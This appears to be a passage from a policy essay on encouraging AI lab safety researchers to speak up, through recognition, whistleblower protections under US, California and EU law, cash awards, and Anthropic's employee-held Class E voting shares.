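### Recognition instead of money

Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack compared money with recognition in an experiment published in 2014. A public health organisation in Lusaka, Zambia, had recruited 1,222 hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms and talk to customers about preventing HIV. The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to four schemes. In the first, hairdressers were unpaid volunteers. In the second, they kept 10% of the price of each pack they sold, and in the third, 90%. In the fourth, they got no money but added a star to a chart in their salon for each pack sold, and those who sold enough in a year were also invited to a ceremony.

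The hairdressers with the stars sold about twice as many packs as those in any other group. Customers could see the chart, so it advertised both the product and the hairdresser's commitment to a good cause. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory that people do more good when others can see it and can't attribute it to greed.

The financial rewards were small, though. A pack sold for about ten US cents, so even a 90% share was worth only nine cents, and most hairdressers sold few packs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a star would motivate people more than a $100,000 bonus. The more useful result for AI labs is that both money and stars had a stronger effect on hairdressers who cared more about the cause, as measured by how much they gave to an HIV charity. If the rewards had crowded out their concern, those hairdressers should have responded less.

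Recognition can also do harm. In another Zambian experiment, Ashraf, Bandiera and Scott Lee found that trainee health workers did better when they expected recognition from their employer or community, but worse when they could compare themselves with one another, especially if they were among the weakest trainees. Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce studied an industrial laundry that began giving awards for good attendance. Employees who had already been perfectly punctual or highly productive became 6 to 8% less productive, apparently because they resented a prize for what they had been doing all along. This is close to crowding out in the strict sense. A lab that announced a prize for raising safety concerns might likewise annoy researchers who had raised them for years.

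Researchers value authorship. A lab could promise to publish a safety researcher's results under her name even when they embarrass the company. She would gain a reputation that she could take to another employer, which might make her less afraid of losing her job. Biologists have accepted lower wages in return for the freedom to publish, which suggests that some scientists would value this promise a lot. However, journals and readers prefer striking results, so authorship does little for someone who repeats routine tests.

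Computing time could be a better reward than money. A lab could give a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model enough computing time to study the flaw properly. Because she couldn't use it for personal expenses, the reward would appeal mainly to people who want to do more research. It would also make up for some of the computing power that safety teams lose to product work, provided the lab doesn't let her use it to make models more capable.

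Authority to stop a release is a different sort of recognition, because it shows that the lab trusts a researcher's judgement. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon also had the right to stop any job they thought unsafe, but the rig still exploded. Stopping a late and expensive well takes more courage than a routine pause of a few minutes on a car line. Researchers might find the authority easier to use if the lab often let them delay small things, such as a single experiment, before they had to delay a flagship model.

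### Legal protection when no law has been broken

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

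Congress has several proposals to close that gap. The strongest, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and the employer couldn't use an agreement signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section.

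Other AI legislation has progressed slowly. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the threshold for "catastrophic" is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The law suits risk evaluators fairly well, but an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw while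 working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly concerns illegal acts.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The channel may help more people than the right to sue, since most employees would rather fix a problem than take their employer to court.

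The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI companies in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive doesn't protect people who report dangers that break no law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that knowingly fails to reduce such a risk may be breaking the law before anyone gets hurt. However, the leading labs do most of their work in the United States, and a researcher in San Francisco who used the European channel would probably still need American law to protect her from dismissal.

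| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who it covers | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | AI employees; contractors too in the defence-bill version | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if catastrophic |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Only where ignoring the danger breaches the AI Act |
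| US securities law | In force | Employees of listed companies | No, unless the company misled investors |

A research team's worry that two weeks of testing is too short might not qualify under any of these rules, because it might be too vague to count as a specific danger and too small to count as a catastrophe.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, more of the dangers that employees report would count as legal violations. But if the final text also overrode SB 53's employee protections without replacing them, risk evaluators in California could have less protection than they have now.

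Even a well-written law is hard to use. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to speak up.

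Experience with financial whistleblowers isn't encouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud at listed companies, which now include Anthropic. Richard Moberly found that government investigators decided only 3.6% of complaints in the employee's favour during the Act's first three years. Some of the other complaints may have been weak, and strong cases may have settled early. Still, a researcher who could lose $2 million in unvested shares for reporting fraud would be unwise to count on winning them back.

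### Cash awards for whistleblowers

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee claimed to have been fired, forced out or given a much worse job.

Dyck and colleagues then looked at healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and anyone who exposes a fraud against it can claim a share of the money it recovers. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare fraud may simply be easier for employees to spot, since many of them see the bills, but the difference is large. The researchers also found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

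In 2010 Congress created a similar programme for securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22% at firms where such rewards were new, relative to firms that state reward laws already covered. If that's right, awards prevent some frauds as well as exposing them, because managers know that any employee could earn a large award by reporting one.

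Awards might also put off people who would have reported for moral reasons. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to hypothetical misconduct under different legal rules. When people found the misconduct morally outrageous, a reward added little and could even reduce their willingness to report it. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could actually report a fraud and earn money for doing so. Rewards substantially increased reporting and did not noticeably crowd out the wish for social approval.

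The laboratory result is somewhat stronger because the participants made real choices. But many safety researchers resemble Feldman and Lobel's outraged employees more than a typical bookkeeper, and a small award might insult them. It could also make their warnings less believable. Lawmakers could let whistleblowers give the award to charity, an option that seemed to restore women's willingness to become blood donors in the Gothenburg experiment.

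The practical obstacle is that most awards are a share of a penalty, and a lawful danger leads to no penalty. Take the researcher from the earlier example, who would risk $100,000 by objecting and has a 5% chance of being right and being heard. SB 53 offers no award, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If California paid 30% of that, her expected award would be

0.05 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $15,000

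This falls far short of covering her risk. To break even, she would need an award of $2 million, which is 30% of a penalty of about $6.7 million. A fund that paid for careful warnings whether or not anyone had broken the law could fill the gap, but somebody would have to decide which warnings deserved payment.

Anthropic's listing may have opened a narrow route to the existing awards. If the company told investors that it had tested a model thoroughly and a researcher knew that it hadn't, she might be able to report securities fraud. Her complaint would be about misleading shareholders, even though she was worried about the model.

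### Anthropic's employee votes

The law protects an employee after she objects, but voting power could give employees a say beforehand without making them richer. When it listed, Anthropic authorised Class E shares for employees other than its co-founders. These shares carry no claim on profits and can vote only on "certain limited matters", according to its filing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as "specified protections".

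Class E is one of five kinds of Anthropic stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and employees | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
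| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of most directors | No |

The founders can win any general vote. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can decide how to cast their joint share of the votes. If no majority of them agrees, the share is divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the joint share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

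But the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and its trustees choose their own successors. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so its power over a release depends on the directors it picks.

Employees seem to matter most when the founders and the trust disagree. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would change the original design, in which a large majority of stockholders could check the trustees, and the majority required would grow over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the company's charter as it stood just before the listing, and presumed that the trust's unpublished agreement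 contained one.

Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei because he wanted to release a model they considered unsafe, and the founders tried to overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need the employees' votes. The employees could protect the trust's decision by refusing, or they could vote to help reverse it, as OpenAI's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal with a letter in 2023.

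It's hard to guess how holders of Class E shares would vote. They also own ordinary shares, so a vote for caution could still cost them money. Their voting power is separate from their wealth only in that they can sell or donate stock without losing their vote. The people who best understand the test results would probably be a minority of the voters, though the others might defer to their colleagues on the safety teams.

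Nothing in these accounts suggests that Class E holders can vote on releasing a model. A lab that wanted employees to have influence over releases could hold a secret ballot of its technical staff before each major one and send the result to the board. If 30% of them thought the model unsafe, the directors would find out, which they might never do in a meeting, and nobody would have had to speak up alone. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, argue that the law should require AI companies to have a safety committee on the board, which would be an obvious place to send the result. A ballot wouldn't correct for shared wishful thinking, though, and a leaked result could be very expensive for a listed company.

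### Which problem each design addresses

These designs address different mechanisms, so a lab needs some idea of its main problem before it chooses.

| Design | Mechanism it could help with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a low incident count | Displacement | Weak, and it can make silence worse |
| Bonus for independently graded safety work | Displacement | Little direct evidence; may reduce interest in the rewarded task |
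| Public recognition | Loss of the motive | One good field experiment in a very different job; mixed results elsewhere |
| Computing time for safety research | Displacement | Untested as a reward, but it directly supplies what safety teams have lacked |
| Legal protection from retaliation | Silence | Clear need, but a poor record under older laws |
| Cash awards for reporting | Silence | Fairly good for fraud; none for lawful dangers |
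| Employee votes or ballots | Silence | Untested at an AI lab |

Two of the five mechanisms are missing from the table. Any of these rewards could affect selection, since a lab that publishes embarrassing results and protects critics should attract people who want to work that way. But no one has run an experiment that offers researchers such a job, and a large enough bonus would also attract people who only want the money.

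Biased judgement is harder to correct with rewards. A researcher who sincerely believes that a model is safe sees nothing to report, so awards and legal protection don't help, and a prize for finding flaws could bias her in the other direction. Paying researchers in cash instead of shares and getting second opinions from people who own no shares would help more, especially if the second evaluator doesn't know the launch date and the lab investigates every disagreement.
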